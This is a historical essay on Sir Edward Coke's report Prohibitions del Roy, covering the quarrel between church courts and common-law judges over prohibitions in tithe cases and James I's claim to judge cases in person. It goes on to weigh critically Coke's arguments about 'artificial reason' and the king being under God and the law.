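# Prohibitions del Roy: Coke, James I and the claim that only trained judges can decide the law

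## What were the church courts and the common-law judges fighting over?

In November 1607 or 1608, Sir Edward Coke, one of the most senior judges in England, told King James I that a king could not decide lawsuits himself. James had remarked that law rests on reason and that he, like the judges, had reason. According to *Prohibitions del Roy*, Coke's own report of the meeting, he replied that cases are decided by an "artificial reason" that takes long study and experience to acquire, and that the king is under God and the law. Lawyers and historians still quote the exchange, both as an early statement that rulers are subject to law and as a claim that legal judgment belongs to people with a particular training.

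The meeting grew out of a long quarrel between the church courts and the common-law courts. They fought most often over tithes, the tenth of a farm's produce that parishioners owed to their clergyman or to whoever had acquired the right to collect it.

### The courts and their business

Three of the king's courts at Westminster applied the common law, which was built up from custom, past decisions and statutes. In Bates' Case, a customs dispute of 1606 whose judgments appear in *Records of Judicial Cases (1606-21)*, Baron Clark of the Exchequer described how the courts divided the work. King's Bench took matters of the Crown, Common Pleas took inheritance and civil contracts, and the Exchequer took the king's revenue and his prerogative (the powers that belong to the king alone). About a dozen judges sat in the three courts, and all of them had made their careers as common lawyers.

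The Church of England ran its own system of courts. An archdeacon's court or a bishop's consistory court usually heard a case first, and the Court of Arches in London heard appeals. Besides religious matters, these courts handled tithes, marriage, legitimacy, wills, legacies, slander and perjury, and one surviving manuscript list of their business has eighty-eight categories. Most of their lawyers were civil lawyers, who had trained in Roman law at the universities and also staffed the admiralty court. Civil lawyers belonged to a separate profession from the common lawyers and competed with them.

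Before the Reformation, the losing party in a church court could appeal to Rome. Henry VIII abolished those appeals, and Usher (1910) points out in *The Reconstruction of the English Church* that the church courts then became the highest authority in their own field. They also became the king's courts, because the king was now head of the Church. Parliament preserved whatever church law did not conflict with statute or common law, but nobody listed what had survived, so the church courts and the common-law judges disagreed about where the church courts' authority ended.

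Litigants could also go to Chancery, where the Lord Chancellor could give relief when the common law gave none, or to Star Chamber, where royal councillors sat with judges. A determined litigant could try several courts in turn. In 1583, during a dispute with some laymen, a bishop of Coventry and Lichfield appeared three times before the Privy Council (the monarch's executive council), twice before the archbishop and twice before the High Commission, a church tribunal that acted under royal commission. He also went to Chancery, Star Chamber, King's Bench, Common Pleas and the county courts.

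Each of those appearances cost money. Judges and their officials drew much of their income from litigants' fees, so a court that lost a class of cases lost income as well as authority. Thomas Ridley, a civil lawyer of the time whom Usher quotes, wrote that the many orders against the church courts began out of rivalry and continued because the common-law courts gained from them. Ridley's own profession was losing the business, so this is more an accusation than evidence. But the incentive was real, and civil lawyers felt it too.

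### How a prohibition worked

In this dispute, the common-law judges used the writ of prohibition, which ordered another court, usually a church court, to stop hearing a case because it lay outside that court's jurisdiction. They used it, for example, in cases about tithes.

By 1600 many parishioners no longer handed over a full tenth of the crop. They or their ancestors had agreed with the parson, often before living memory, on a fixed payment instead, which lawyers called a *modus decimandi* (a manner of tithing). Prices rose steeply over the sixteenth century while the fixed payments stayed the same, so clergymen grew poorer. Richard Bancroft, archbishop of Canterbury from 1604, wanted to rebuild their incomes, and one way was to collect the full tenth again.

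Suppose that a farmer's hay is worth £5 a year, so a tenth is ten shillings. A new vicar sues him for that amount in the bishop's court, setting out the claim in a document called a libel. The farmer pleads that, by custom, his family has always paid one shilling instead. The church judge may well reject this defence. Church lawyers held that a valid substitute had to be worth close to the tenth it replaced, and one shilling is far too little. They also wanted two witnesses whose evidence agreed, and the farmer may have only one elderly neighbour.

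So the farmer hires a common lawyer, who tells the judges of the Common Pleas that the bishop's court has refused his client's custom and is meddling in a matter for the common law. If the statement looks sufficient on its face, the judges issue a prohibition, and the suit in the bishop's court must stop. The two sides later argue at Westminster about which court should have the case. If the judges decide it belongs in the bishop's court, they issue a second writ, a consultation, telling the church judge to resume the case. Otherwise the prohibition stands, and the common-law court tries whether the custom exists. One witness can be enough there, and the court upholds the bargain if the parties made it, without asking whether a shilling is a fair exchange for ten shillings' worth of hay.

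In 1553 King's Bench granted a prohibition to a man who said that a single payment of twelve pence had replaced his tithes. In the 1590s a vicar sued a parishioner for tithes of hay. The church court refused the parishioner's plea of custom, and the common-law judges intervened because, they said, church courts would accept only payment in kind. Church lawyers flatly denied this. Usher went through the surviving reports but could not establish which side was right more often.

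Both sides could find support in the law. A statute of 1549 required anyone claiming tithes to sue only before a church judge. But many tithes had passed to laymen when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. Laymen bought and sold them like any other property, and disputes over property belonged in the common-law courts at Westminster. Past decisions also conflicted. The Common Pleas held that a man could have a prohibition if the church court required two witnesses and he had only one, but King's Bench held that he could not.

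With a little ingenuity, a lawyer could take almost any quarrel to either court. In one case, a villager properly set aside his tithe corn but then left it in a locked yard, where it spoiled before the parson could fetch it. The church lawyer saw this as a suit for tithes, while the common lawyer saw it as a factual question about whether someone had locked a gate. Coke was counsel in the case and lost with the same argument that he later pressed against Bancroft as a judge.

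Usher found that clergymen sought prohibitions as often as their parishioners did, so the dispute was not simply one of laymen defending their money against the clergy. The usual applicant was whoever had lost, or expected to lose, in the church court, and the writ served as an appeal that the law did not otherwise allow. In *Dullingham v. Kyfeley*, the lay owner of some tithes sued a farmer for them in a church court, and neither man objected to being there. A clergyman from the next village then obtained a prohibition against the suit, on the ground that the tithes had long ago been replaced by a payment to him of thirteen cheeses a year. Usher's evidence is lopsided, as he admits, because law reporters wrote down the doubtful cases and passed over the routine ones. Still, it suggests that most litigants cared little about the principle their judges were fighting over.

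### Bancroft's complaint

Bancroft turned these scattered disputes into a conflict between institutions. In October 1605 he submitted a long list of grievances to the Privy Council in the name of the whole clergy. Coke later called the document *Articuli Cleri*, "articles of the clergy".

Bancroft complained that the common-law courts had sent the Court of Arches 488 prohibitions during Elizabeth's reign and another 82 since James's accession in 1603. That averages about eleven a year over Elizabeth's forty-four years and more than thirty a year under James. But the civil lawyers themselves dated the sharp increase to about 1590, and if most of the 488 came after that, the rate had hardly changed under James. The judges replied that since 1603 King's Bench had issued 251 prohibitions to all the church courts together and the Common Pleas 62, and that 180 of these 313 concerned a customary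 payment in place of tithes.

Other complaints concerned how the judges issued prohibitions. They often granted one on a lawyer's bare assertion, without reading the libel to check what the church court case was about. A prohibition might forbid a suit over tithe pigeons when the actual suit concerned wool and lambs. Bancroft's best example was a parishioner who claimed exemption from all tithes because he had once cured the minister's cold with a cup of buttered beer. People could get a prohibition even after losing two or three times in the church courts, and so could plaintiffs who had chosen the church court themselves and then saw the case going badly. Bancroft suggested that only Chancery should issue prohibitions based on bare assertion.

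The judges answered in the spring of 1606 and conceded almost nothing. They said a prohibition was a matter of right, not favour, so anyone with a plausible claim to one must have it, even if the judge expected the claim to fail later. They blamed quarrelsome ministers for demanding tithes that their parishes had never paid. Usher, a historian of the Church, thinks the clergy's charges were mostly true. He clearly sympathises with Bancroft, but the judges' replies do little to rebut the charges in detail.

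The harder problem was that the common-law judges claimed that they alone could decide when a prohibition should issue. That made them judges in their own cause, since every prohibition enlarged their jurisdiction at the expense of another court's. The church courts had no matching writ to send back, and in 1598 the bishops had mildly asked why they should not have one. Bancroft argued that the king should settle the boundary if neither side could do so fairly. In his view, all jurisdiction, spiritual and temporal, came from the Crown, so the king could judge what was amiss in either branch. On Usher's reading, Bancroft was asking James only to break a deadlock between two sets of royal judges, not yet to try lawsuits himself. The common lawyers would not accept even that. They held that the law was whatever their courts declared it to be, and that only Parliament could change it.

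In May 1606, James believed that a round of conferences had more or less ended the dispute between the church courts and the common-law judges. About a month later, he made Coke chief justice of the Common Pleas.

Coke must have looked like a safe choice for the bench. Born in 1552, he had been attorney general, the Crown's chief lawyer, since 1594, and had prosecuted Sir Walter Raleigh and the Gunpowder plotters. As attorney general he had advised that bishops could remove ministers who refused to conform, and that no common-law writ could stop them. As a judge, he defended the common-law courts with the same energy and learning. Judges served at the king's pleasure, so James could remove one without proving misconduct, as he did with Coke in 1616.

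### The High Commission and Fuller's case

Prohibitions against the High Commission touched the king more closely than those in tithe cases. An ordinary church court could do little more than excommunicate people. The High Commission, which rested on a statute of 1559, could summon people from anywhere in England and Wales, and it claimed the power to fine and imprison them. It also used the *ex officio* oath, which made suspects swear to answer truthfully before they knew the questions. Bancroft relied on the Commission to discipline Puritans, the Protestants who wanted further reform of the Church and whose ministers often refused its ceremonies. Puritan lawyers therefore looked to the common-law courts to cripple the Commission. By 1605 the judges had released some of its prisoners and upheld prohibitions on the ground that it had no authority to fine or imprison.

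The High Commission's powers were tested in 1607. Thomas Ladd, a Yarmouth merchant, had attended private religious meetings at the house of a minister whom the Church had removed. When the Commission summoned him, he refused to take the oath unless he could first read the answers he had given to an earlier court. Nicholas Fuller, a barrister and member of Parliament, asked King's Bench to free Ladd and another prisoner, and argued that the Commission had no lawful power to imprison, fine or impose the oath on anyone. The Commission then imprisoned Fuller for what he had said in court. Two judges of King's Bench granted him a prohibition, but after a fuller hearing the judges kept only the charge of contempt for the common law and let the Commission proceed against him for heresy and schism. The Commission fined him and kept him in prison, and in November 1607 the courts were still hearing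 arguments for his release.

By then the dispute had grown from hay and cheeses to whether common-law judges could decide the limits of a tribunal that the king himself had commissioned. Archbishop Bancroft took it to James. According to Coke, he now asked for much more than in 1605. He argued that the king could decide in person whenever there was doubt about what the church courts could hear, whether under the tithe statutes, the High Commission's statute or any other rule without express authority in law. He also argued that the judges were only the king's delegates, and that the king could take any case he pleased from them.

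## Why did James I think a king could judge cases himself?

Bancroft's argument matched what James already believed. James had been king of Scots since infancy and, by his own account, had practised government since he was twelve. In Scotland he had judged people in person and had written two books that described judging as a central part of a king's work. According to one manuscript account of the conferences on the church courts, he began by calling himself the supreme judge and saying he could sit in any court in Westminster Hall if he pleased.

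### Judging in Scotland

Scottish kings traditionally administered justice in person, above all in criminal cases. All James's sixteenth-century predecessors had taken part, as had the regents who governed for him when he was a child, and people expected it of a good king. In 1592 the minister Robert Bruce complained in a sermon that James did not travel the country each year to do justice, as the prophet Samuel had. James attended criminal courts in 1589 and 1590, visited the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, and sat in the Scottish Privy Council, which heard many kinds of case. The records often show only that he was present, but in a few cases he clearly acted as a judge.

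Several of these cases involved preachers. In December 1585 the Council questioned a minister named James Gibson about a seditious sermon. Gibson defended it step by step, with the king commenting on each point. James accepted the reasoning until Gibson concluded that a king who upheld wicked acts against God should be "rooted out". Gibson was imprisoned in Edinburgh Castle at his own expense.

In 1596 another minister, David Black, argued that the Church should be the first to judge what he had preached. James himself rejected this argument, holding that the case was wholly civil. The Council, which included James, then agreed that it could try Black, found him guilty and left the sentence to the king. In Scotland, James was already ruling in person on the boundary between church and secular jurisdiction, as Bancroft later wanted him to do in England.

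James explained his reasons for judging most fully in June 1591, at the trial of a jury. Robert Bowes, an English agent, sent London a note of what he said, which survives among the state papers in British History Online's *James VI* (1936). The jury had tried Barbara Napier, one of the accused in the North Berwick witch trials. Prosecutors alleged that she had tried to kill James by raising storms while he was at sea and by melting a wax image of him. They also alleged that the Earl of Bothwell, a possible claimant to the throne, was behind the plot. The jurors convicted her of consulting witches but acquitted her of the most serious charges. The Crown then prosecuted them for their verdict, using a rare procedure called the assize of error.

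James prepared carefully for the hearing. Two days before it, he asked the judges of the Session which witnesses the law allowed in cases of treason and heresy. They were reluctant to answer because they heard civil cases, not criminal ones, but he pressed them, and they resolved that women, children, disreputable people and accomplices could testify. At the hearing, some of the jurors submitted to the king's will at once. The ten who were not his servants asked for a lawyer because they did not know the law. Their lawyer said that they had followed their consciences and would submit if they had erred. James objected to the word "if", and the lawyer withdrew it.

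In his speech James admitted that his presence might seem strange. He said that earlier kings had not usually sat in criminal cases and that he had done so only twice himself. This is hard to reconcile with the Scottish tradition of royal justice, unless he meant only the central courts in Edinburgh. He said a king should not sit where a defendant's life was at stake, because that might look harsh and the civil law forbade it, but could sit where only property was at stake, as in a prosecution for a false verdict. The Roman-law tradition contains no such rule, and James did not follow it himself. In 1601 another English agent reported that he had become a great "justicer" and had executed five gentlemen for stealing and coining.

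James's main reason was practical. He said that in Scotland a criminal's friends first kept him from arrest and then got him off, through feud, favour or a false jury. Lesser judges gave way to the same pressures. James claimed to be impartial, and said that God had made him a king and judge to judge righteously. He then pardoned the jurors, because he thought them ignorant rather than disloyal. He said that knowing the civil law was the business of the lords of the Session, and joked that he would not appoint any of the jurors to join them.

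This is a good argument for having a judge whom powerful families cannot frighten, but a weaker one for having James judge this case, since the jurors had cleared a woman of trying to kill him. He insisted that he was not acting for himself, and he let the jurors go. But he had settled the rules of evidence beforehand, and he said openly that he meant the prosecution as a warning to later juries.

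### The king on God's throne

James set out the theory behind this practice in *The Trew Law of Free Monarchies* (1598), where he took a list of royal duties from the Bible. A king must give justice and judgment to his people, as David said, and decide every controversy among them, as Solomon did. James cited the story of two women who claimed the same baby, in which Solomon found the true mother by proposing to cut the child in half. He also quoted the passage in which the Israelites ask Samuel for a king who will judge them. His readers knew these stories well and took them as evidence of what kings were for.

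James also argued from history. He said that Scotland's first king, Fergus, had come from Ireland to a thinly populated land, and that Fergus and his successors had later created ranks, parliaments and laws. In his view, kings had therefore made the laws and did not owe their position to them. James argued that William the Conqueror had likewise given England its law by force. He concluded that a king could interpret a law when it was doubtful and soften it when it was harsh. Fergus is a legendary figure, but James's case for the king as judge rested mainly on scripture and did not depend on Fergus.

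*Basilicon Doron*, which James wrote for his eldest son, Henry, is more practical. In its second book, *Of a Kings Dvetie in His Office*, he told Henry that most of a king's work was deciding questions of *meum* and *tuum* ("mine" and "thine"), the property disputes that were the everyday business of the civil courts. When Henry sat in judgment he would be sitting on God's throne, and he must neither favour the rich nor pity the poor. He should study the laws, since he could not judge by what he did not know, and he should visit the Session often and watch the judges for bribery.

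But James also advised Henry to leave everything to the ordinary courts, to avoid confusion, and to make it his own task to call each official to account. He told Henry to sit regularly in his Council, but only to deal with matters of state and to restrain powerful oppressors. A king who followed all of James's advice would judge some cases but spend more time supervising the people who judged the rest.

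English kings had no comparable habit of judging cases. English preachers and playwrights sometimes portrayed rulers as judges, and English legal authorities offered support for both sides of the question, but there is no evidence that James took part in the routine work of the English courts. To claim the power to judge in England, he needed an argument that did not depend on Scottish custom.

### What a king keeps when he appoints judges

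Bancroft supplied one when he called the judges the king's delegates. James gave his own version in June 1616, some years after the meeting with Coke, in *A Speach in the Starre-Chamber*. With Bancroft's conclusion added, the argument has four steps:

1. Judging belongs to God, and kings judge as God's deputies on earth.
2. Judges hold their power from the king, just as he holds his from God.
3. A king who gives this power to judges does not lose it himself.
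4. The king can therefore decide any case that his judges could decide.

For the second step, James used the story of Moses and Jethro. Moses at first judged all the Israelites' disputes alone, until the work wore him out and the people grew dissatisfied. His father-in-law, Jethro, advised him to appoint judges for the easier questions and keep the harder ones. James held that every orderly monarchy had followed this pattern, though the number of judges and the arrangement of courts varied by country.

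For the third step, he borrowed two terms from medieval scholastic philosophy. He said that judges receive judicial power *cumulativè* and not *privativè*. A privative grant deprives the giver of what he grants, as when a man sells a horse. With a cumulative grant, both people have it, as when a householder gives a servant a key to the door and keeps one for himself. On this view, James had as much power to judge after appointing a chief justice as before.

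The conclusion depends on that third step, which the story of Moses only partly supports. Moses gave away the easy cases and kept the hard ones, so each case had its proper judge. The story does not show that he could take back an easy case whenever he liked, which is the power Bancroft claimed for James. It fits Bancroft's narrower request of 1605 much better, that the king settle the boundary between the two sets of courts. James took this position in 1616, when he said that keeping every court within its bounds was a king's proper work.

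James had also conceded in *The Trew Law* that even a prince could not justly take back privileges that he or his predecessors had granted to any rank of subjects. He used this to argue that a people could not recover the power they had handed to their king. If a subject's right to have his case heard in the ordinary courts was a privilege of this kind, James could not justly take it back. He might have answered that a judge held an office from the king, not a privilege, but this would not have addressed a litigant's claim to be heard in those courts.

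Bancroft and Lord Ellesmere, the Lord Chancellor, apparently also accepted that James had some personal power to judge. Both had an interest in the matter, since Bancroft wanted protection for the church courts and Ellesmere presided over Chancery, another rival of the common-law courts. But they were the highest clergyman and the highest legal officer in England, so the idea was not peculiar to a foreign king.

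### Bodin's advice against it

The French jurist Jean Bodin, whose *République* was in James's library from about 1577, had already examined whether a prince should judge in person. In *The six books of a common-weale*, the English translation of 1606, Bodin first made the case in favour, more fully than James did. He argued that subjects owe their prince obedience in person, so he owes them justice in person. A magistrate may take bribes, and may cling to the exact words of a law that he has no power to relax. A prince can go straight to the equity of the case, and since nobody can appeal from him, his judgment ends the lawsuit. Even the losers go home half contented, because the king has heard them. Bodin also told of an old woman who petitioned the emperor Hadrian. When he said he had no time for her, she told him to stop reigning, and he then did her justice.

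Bodin then rejected the conclusion, writing that judging in person was neither necessary nor good for the subjects unless princes were as far above other people as gods are above men. Subjects copy their ruler, and they copy his vices more readily than his virtues. When Francis I of France had his hair cropped to treat a head wound, courtiers and common people cropped theirs too. Even a good prince will sooner or later do something foolish in public, and subjects who become familiar with him come to despise him and then disobey him. If he tries to prevent this by appearing in terrifying majesty, his subjects will fear him and stop loving him. Bodin also warned that rulers had ruined themselves by seeming to favour one side in a dispute.

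These objections concern prudence and do not deny the prince's power to judge. Bodin agreed with James about the source of the magistrates' authority, since he wrote that sovereigns pass on to them the power to command, but he thought that a wise prince would let them use it. James rejected that advice but adopted some of the caution behind it. He said in 1616 that he had stayed away from cases touching his own prerogative or profit, because people would think he had come for his own advantage, and from great cases between private parties, because he might seem to favour one of them. In 1617 he added that he ought not to judge disputes over jurisdiction, for fear of appearing partial. The quarrel over prohibitions was such a dispute, so by his later rule he should not have judged it. But he treated the rule as his own choice, which he was free to drop.

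### Where the power comes from and how a king may use it

Even if James was right that every judge in England held a share of a power that remained wholly his, that would establish only where judicial power came from. He would still have needed to show that he could use it himself, outside the established courts and without their procedures.

James made much the same distinction in March 1610, in *A Speach to the Lords and Commons of the Parliament at White-Hall*. He told the members that kings were judges over all their subjects in all causes and answered only to God. But he distinguished the first kings, whose will had served as law, from the kings of settled kingdoms, who had bound themselves by their laws and their coronation oaths. He said that a king in a settled kingdom became a tyrant if he stopped ruling by his laws, and that questions about his own prerogative and his subjects'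 property belonged to the common law. He had reason to sound moderate because he was asking this Parliament for money, but he still called it sedition to dispute what a king might do at the height of his power.

Lawmaking, which James discussed in the same speech, is a closer parallel. He said that only the king properly makes laws, but at his people's request, and that in England the king was absolute in lawmaking when he acted with his Parliament. If the king could hold the power to make law but use it only through Parliament, he could also hold the power to judge but use it only through his courts.

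## What does Coke's report say, and is its argument sound?

Coke's answer to Bancroft rested on much the same distinction. He accepted that justice in England was the king's, but argued that the king gave it through his courts and could not judge cases on his own. He also argued that James did not know enough law to judge. People who quote the report usually quote this second argument, but the first takes up most of the text. The first would also bar a king who did know enough law, whom the second would allow to judge.

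### How the text fits together

*Prohibitions del Roy* fills about two printed pages. Coke wrote it in law French, the dialect English lawyers used for their notes. An unknown translator translated it into English for the Twelfth Reports, which appeared in 1656, twenty-two years after Coke's death. A lawyer named Bulstrode, whose approval appears in the book, complained that he had seen it only after the printer had finished, and that it was full of "grosse mistakes, omissions, misprintings, and imperfections".

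The report's most famous sentence contains a slip in the version that lawyers usually cite, where Coke calls law "an act" that takes long study and experience. The 1658 edition has "an art", which must be right, because the French has *un arte*. One of the French manuscripts lacks the clause about long study.

In *James I and Sir Edward Coke* (1903), Usher divided Coke's report into four parts that fit together badly. The first is Bancroft's claim, in tangled prose, and the second is Coke's denial, which is clearer but heavy. The third is a mass of precedents, many of them about whether a king can arrest people. The fourth is the lively exchange about reason, which follows without transition. Usher suggested that Coke wrote down his answer some time after the meeting and added precedents from his notebooks, many of them introduced by *vide* ("see"). If so, the legal argument is best read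 as a lawyer's brief, whatever Coke said to the king.

The last precedent before the exchange comes from the parliament roll for the seventeenth year of Richard II (1393–94). Richard had decided a land dispute, and his judgment was later repealed because the matter belonged to the common law. The next words in the report are "then the King said", but this king is James. Readers who miss the citation take both kings for James, so popular accounts often wrongly describe a land dispute that James decided and Coke overturned.

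*Prohibitions del Roy* records a conference, not the decision of a dispute. James had given no judgment for Coke to reverse, and the text mentions no parties and no court order. Steve Sheppard, who edited *The Selected Writings and Speeches of Sir Edward Coke* (2003), prints it under the heading "In Conference Before the King" and describes it as Coke's notes of a conference. Coke says that all the judges agreed with him, which would give his answer considerable weight as legal opinion, but it did not bind anyone as a judgment would.

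### Who gives the judgment?

Coke's main point was that the king "in his own person cannot adjudge any case", whether it concerned a crime or a dispute between subjects. He first cited the Latin formula clerks used to record judgments, *ideo consideratum est per curiam*, "therefore it is decided by the court". The king could sit in King's Bench, but the court gave the judgment, and he could sit in Star Chamber only to consult the judges on particular questions. In law he was always present in his courts, so he could never lose a suit by failing to appear, but this presence did not make him the judge.

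Coke accepted that the king could judge, but only in the upper house of Parliament and with the assent of the lords and bishops. There he was supreme judge over all other judges. King's Bench could reverse a Common Pleas judgment for error, and the upper house could do the same to a King's Bench judgment.

The clerks' formula is weak evidence by itself. It records how judgments normally came about, and James could have replied that a king who sat on the bench was part of the court. Coke made a fuller case in the *Fourth Part of the Institutes*, his survey of the English courts, published in 1644. He wrote that the king had committed all his judicial power to one court or another, and that a man's submission to the king's personal judgment in a matter committed to others had no effect. He added that kings had sat in King's Bench, with the judges on a lower bench at their feet, but that even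 then only the judges could give judgment.

Coke also held that when a statute fined an offender "at the will of the King", the judges set the fine, because the king expressed his will through his judges and his law. A later defender of royal power objected that this gave the judges the same discretion they denied to the king. The objection has some force, although a higher court could at least correct a judge's decision.

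None of this defeats James's theory that a king keeps whatever power he gives to his judges. If the king "committed" his power to the courts, Coke needed to explain why the king could not take some of it back. A marginal note in the same chapter suggests an answer, which is that the king appoints the judges but the law gives them their ordinary jurisdiction. Coke added that the jurisdiction of King's Bench was original and not delegated. On this view, Bancroft was wrong to call the judges the king's delegates, and James had no power over their cases to take back.

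But Coke never settled on this view. A few lines later he described how earlier kings had created chief justices by royal letters, to hold office for as long as the king pleased, and noted that people had once called the judges the king's lieutenants. Those facts suit James's theory rather well. Much of Coke's own history made the king the source of the courts' power, which undercut his argument that their power came from the law.

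Coke's better evidence is that the system of courts had become fixed. By 1607 they had their own procedures and records and a settled order of appeal, and the judges swore to do justice according to the law and custom of England. One can accept that a king set up this system and still deny that he could bypass it whenever he liked. James himself said something similar about making laws through Parliament.

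### Royal orders and remedies

Coke next cited the Statute of Northampton of 1328, which barred anyone from using the great or little seal, with which the king authenticated his orders, to disturb or delay justice. If such an order arrived, the judges were to proceed anyway. Coke concluded that the king could not take a case out of his courts and decide it himself.

This inference is sound but limited. If the king may not even delay a lawsuit, he can hardly remove it from the courts, which is the power Bancroft claimed for him. But the statute does not cover a dispute that both parties bring straight to the king, and Coke admitted that the king could halt a case of his own.

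Coke had other statutes to support his argument. The Statute of Marlborough of 1267 provided that great and small alike were to have justice in the king's court. Magna Carta, the charter of liberties first granted in 1215, barred taking anyone's freedom or property unless his peers had lawfully judged him or the law of the land allowed it. A statute of 1354 promised due process to every man, "of what Estate or Condition that he be". Together these gave subjects a strong claim to a regular hearing, but they did not expressly bar the king from presiding at one.

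Some of the references are wrong as printed. The text cites a statute of 1369 for the rule that nobody should have to answer a charge without due process, but that statute concerns the king's butler, who had been seizing merchants' wine. Given Bulstrode's complaint, this is probably a printer's or copyist's error, and the statute of 1354 supports much the same rule.

Coke then argued from the lack of a remedy against the king. He cited a Year Book, one of the medieval collections of law reports, in which Chief Justice Hussey recalled what an earlier chief justice, Sir John Markham, had told Edward IV. Markham had said that a king could not arrest a man on suspicion of treason or felony, although any of his subjects could, because a man wrongly arrested could sue a subject but not the king. Coke extended the point from arrests to judgments and asked what remedy a party would have if the king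 decided the case.

Usher thought that Coke brought in the arrest cases because his precedents on judging were somewhat vague. Arresting and judging do differ, because a litigant could not sue even an ordinary judge for a bad judgment (the judges' immunity is the subject of *Floyd and Barker*, also in the Twelfth Reports). The litigant's remedy was to have a higher court reverse the judgment. So Coke's argument has to be about appeals. A party who lost in the Common Pleas had two more courts to try, while a party who lost before the king would have none.

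In that form, the argument is probably the best in the report. It does not depend on whether a particular king is wise or honest, and it explains why the established courts were worth protecting. Coke also cited a case from Edward III's reign in which the king's council had reversed a judgment. The reversal was void because the council was not a place for reversing judgments. Even people close to the king could not create a new route of appeal through it.

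However, the argument does not show that the king should never have the last word. Some court must decide last, and Coke placed the king in that court. Bodin had listed finality among the advantages of a prince's judgment. Under Coke's scheme, though, a case reached the king only after other judges had heard it, and he needed the lords' assent to decide it.

Lawyers went on using the arrest precedent. After the Petition of Right of 1628, which Parliament had directed partly against imprisonment without stated cause, a barrister named Ask argued for the release of a prisoner called Stroud. He cited Markham's remark to show that even the king's own warrant could not justify the imprisonment, according to British History Online's *Appendix* of legal cases.

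### Had no king judged since the Conquest?

Coke's boldest historical claim was that since the Norman Conquest no king had "assumed to himself to give any judgment in any cause whatsoever" concerning the administration of justice. The last precedent he cites contradicts this, because Richard II had heard a land dispute and given sentence. The precedent does support the more modest claim that a king's personal judgment in a common-law matter could not stand, and Coke would have done better to claim only that.

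Other evidence is less clear. James later said that his predecessors, especially Henry VII, had sat in Star Chamber, and Coke agreed that a king could sit there but not that he could give judgment. The defender of royal power who objected to Coke's treatment of fines also quoted a statute of Henry IV about felons arraigned "before the Kings Justices" and "before the King himself". This wording proves little because, as Coke explained in the *Fourth Part of the Institutes*, *coram rege*, "before the king", was the name for cases in King's Bench, and clerks used it whether or not the king was in the room.

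Earlier legal writers gave Coke some support. Sir John Fortescue, a fifteenth-century chief justice, wrote that no king of England was seen to give judgment with his own lips. In 1557 William Staunford held that the king could not judge treason or felony, because he would be partial. That reason applies to crimes, which the Crown prosecuted, but not to private disputes such as a quarrel between two farmers over hay. James had announced a similar rule in Scotland in 1591 for trials of life and death.

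There was also authority against Coke. In 1505 Robert Brudenell, a common lawyer, called the king the chief justice of the realm. Coke knew the remark and tried to limit it, saying that the king had this title only because he was supreme judge in the upper house. James Morice had described the king's role much more broadly in a 1578 lecture to law students, calling him the supreme judge, who ought to judge all lawsuits according to law or cause others to judge them. The second option is compatible with Coke's position, but Morice plainly thought the king could also judge cases himself.

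The common lawyers largely agreed that English kings did not usually judge cases themselves, but they agreed less about whether kings were entitled to. Coke wrote as though the practice settled the question of entitlement. Long disuse is a respectable argument in a system built on custom, and James had no English habit of royal judging to cite in reply. But disuse does not justify a claim as absolute as Coke's, that the king could not personally decide any case.

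Coke's argument has another gap, which is easy to miss because the report is so emphatic. He argued almost entirely against Bancroft's larger claim, that the king could take any case from the judges, and hardly addressed the narrower one, that the king could decide which matters belonged to the church courts. He answered Bancroft's argument that scripture gave kings this authority only by saying that people marvelled at the archbishop for daring to make it.

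Coke dealt with the boundary between the church and common-law courts in another report, *Nicholas Fuller's Case*. There the common-law judges resolved that they alone could interpret the statute and the royal letters that gave the High Commission its powers. They reasoned that church judges would readily enlarge their own jurisdiction if allowed to define it. That was a fair suspicion, but it applied equally to the common-law judges, which was why Bancroft had wanted the king to draw the line. Coke might have answered that the king was not neutral about the High Commission, because it was his own tribunal and nobody may judge his own cause. But that answer would not have covered an ordinary dispute over tithes.

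### Could a king who knew the law have judged?

In the report, James then said that law rested on reason and that the judges were not the only people who had it. Coke replied that God had given the king excellent knowledge and great natural gifts, but that he "was not learned in the laws of his realm of England". Coke said that cases about the lives, inheritances and goods of the king's subjects called for "artificial reason", meaning trained legal judgment, and that the law was the "golden met-wand", or measuring rod, for trying them.

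If James had spent twenty years at the English bar before he came to the throne, and had become as good a lawyer as Coke, this would have answered Coke's objection that he had not studied the law. Coke's other points would not have been affected. When the king sat in King's Bench, the court would still give the judgment, and an order under his seal still could not delay a lawsuit. A man who lost his land by the king's sentence would still have nowhere to appeal, and the king would still have no precedent of earlier kings judging cases.

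A judge who had learned little law would fail Coke's test of training, but his judgments would still bind the parties until a higher court reversed them, because he held the office. Ignorance of the law is a good reason for a king not to judge, but it legally bars him only if the law requires judges to be trained, and Coke cited no authority for such a requirement. His precedents all concern the courts and the king's relation to them.

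Coke did not say how much study would be enough, or who would decide when the king had done it. James seems to have noticed this gap. In 1616 he told Star Chamber that he had resolved at the start of his reign to keep silent for seven years while he learned the laws of England, and that he had now served a double apprenticeship. It is doubtful how much law he learned while governing a country, but his answer was the right kind because it accepted Coke's standard and claimed to have met it.

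Coke's standard is also hard to reconcile with his account of the courts. He had just described the upper house as the supreme court of the realm, but the lords and bishops who sat there were not required to have studied law. If only long study fits a man to judge questions of life and property, most of them were unfit to correct the judges of King's Bench. Coke could have defended the Lords on the ground that they took advice from the judges, as they did about a peerage in another case in the Twelfth Reports, but a king could take such advice too.

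The idea that judges need special qualities was old. The thirteenth-century legal writer known as Bracton, in a passage the Ames Foundation has put online, used the image of a sword in a madman's hand to warn against unfit judges. He also wrote that a judge must be strong as well as wise, so that he would not fear powerful people. Coke stressed learning, while James had claimed the strength for himself at the jurors' trial in 1591.

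### Under God and the law

According to Coke, James took great offence and said that this would put him under the law, and that it was treason to say so. Coke answered with Bracton's maxim that no man is above the king, but that God and the law are (*sub Deo et lege*, "under God and the law").

This was a good reply to an accusation of treason, since it showed that a respected authority had said the same thing more than three centuries earlier. But it is a poor argument against royal judging, because judges are also under the law and still decide cases. A king under the law could do the same, provided he followed it.

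Coke quoted the part of Bracton that helped him, but Bracton himself seems to have thought that the king was the proper judge. In the text published by the Harvard Law School Library, Bracton asks who ought to judge in matters belonging to the realm, and answers that it is the king himself and no other, if he could do it alone. This is much closer to James's story of Moses and Jethro than to anything in Coke's report. The Ames Foundation's selection of Bracton's passages on kingship also includes his statement that the king has no equal within his realm.

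Later medieval lawyers did not consistently support Coke's view either. Seipp, in *Magna Carta in the Late Middle Ages*, found that in the Year Books they treated Magna Carta as a minor statute and often placed the king above the law. Coke presented his view as one that English lawyers had always held, but some of the lawyers he relied on had held a view closer to James's.

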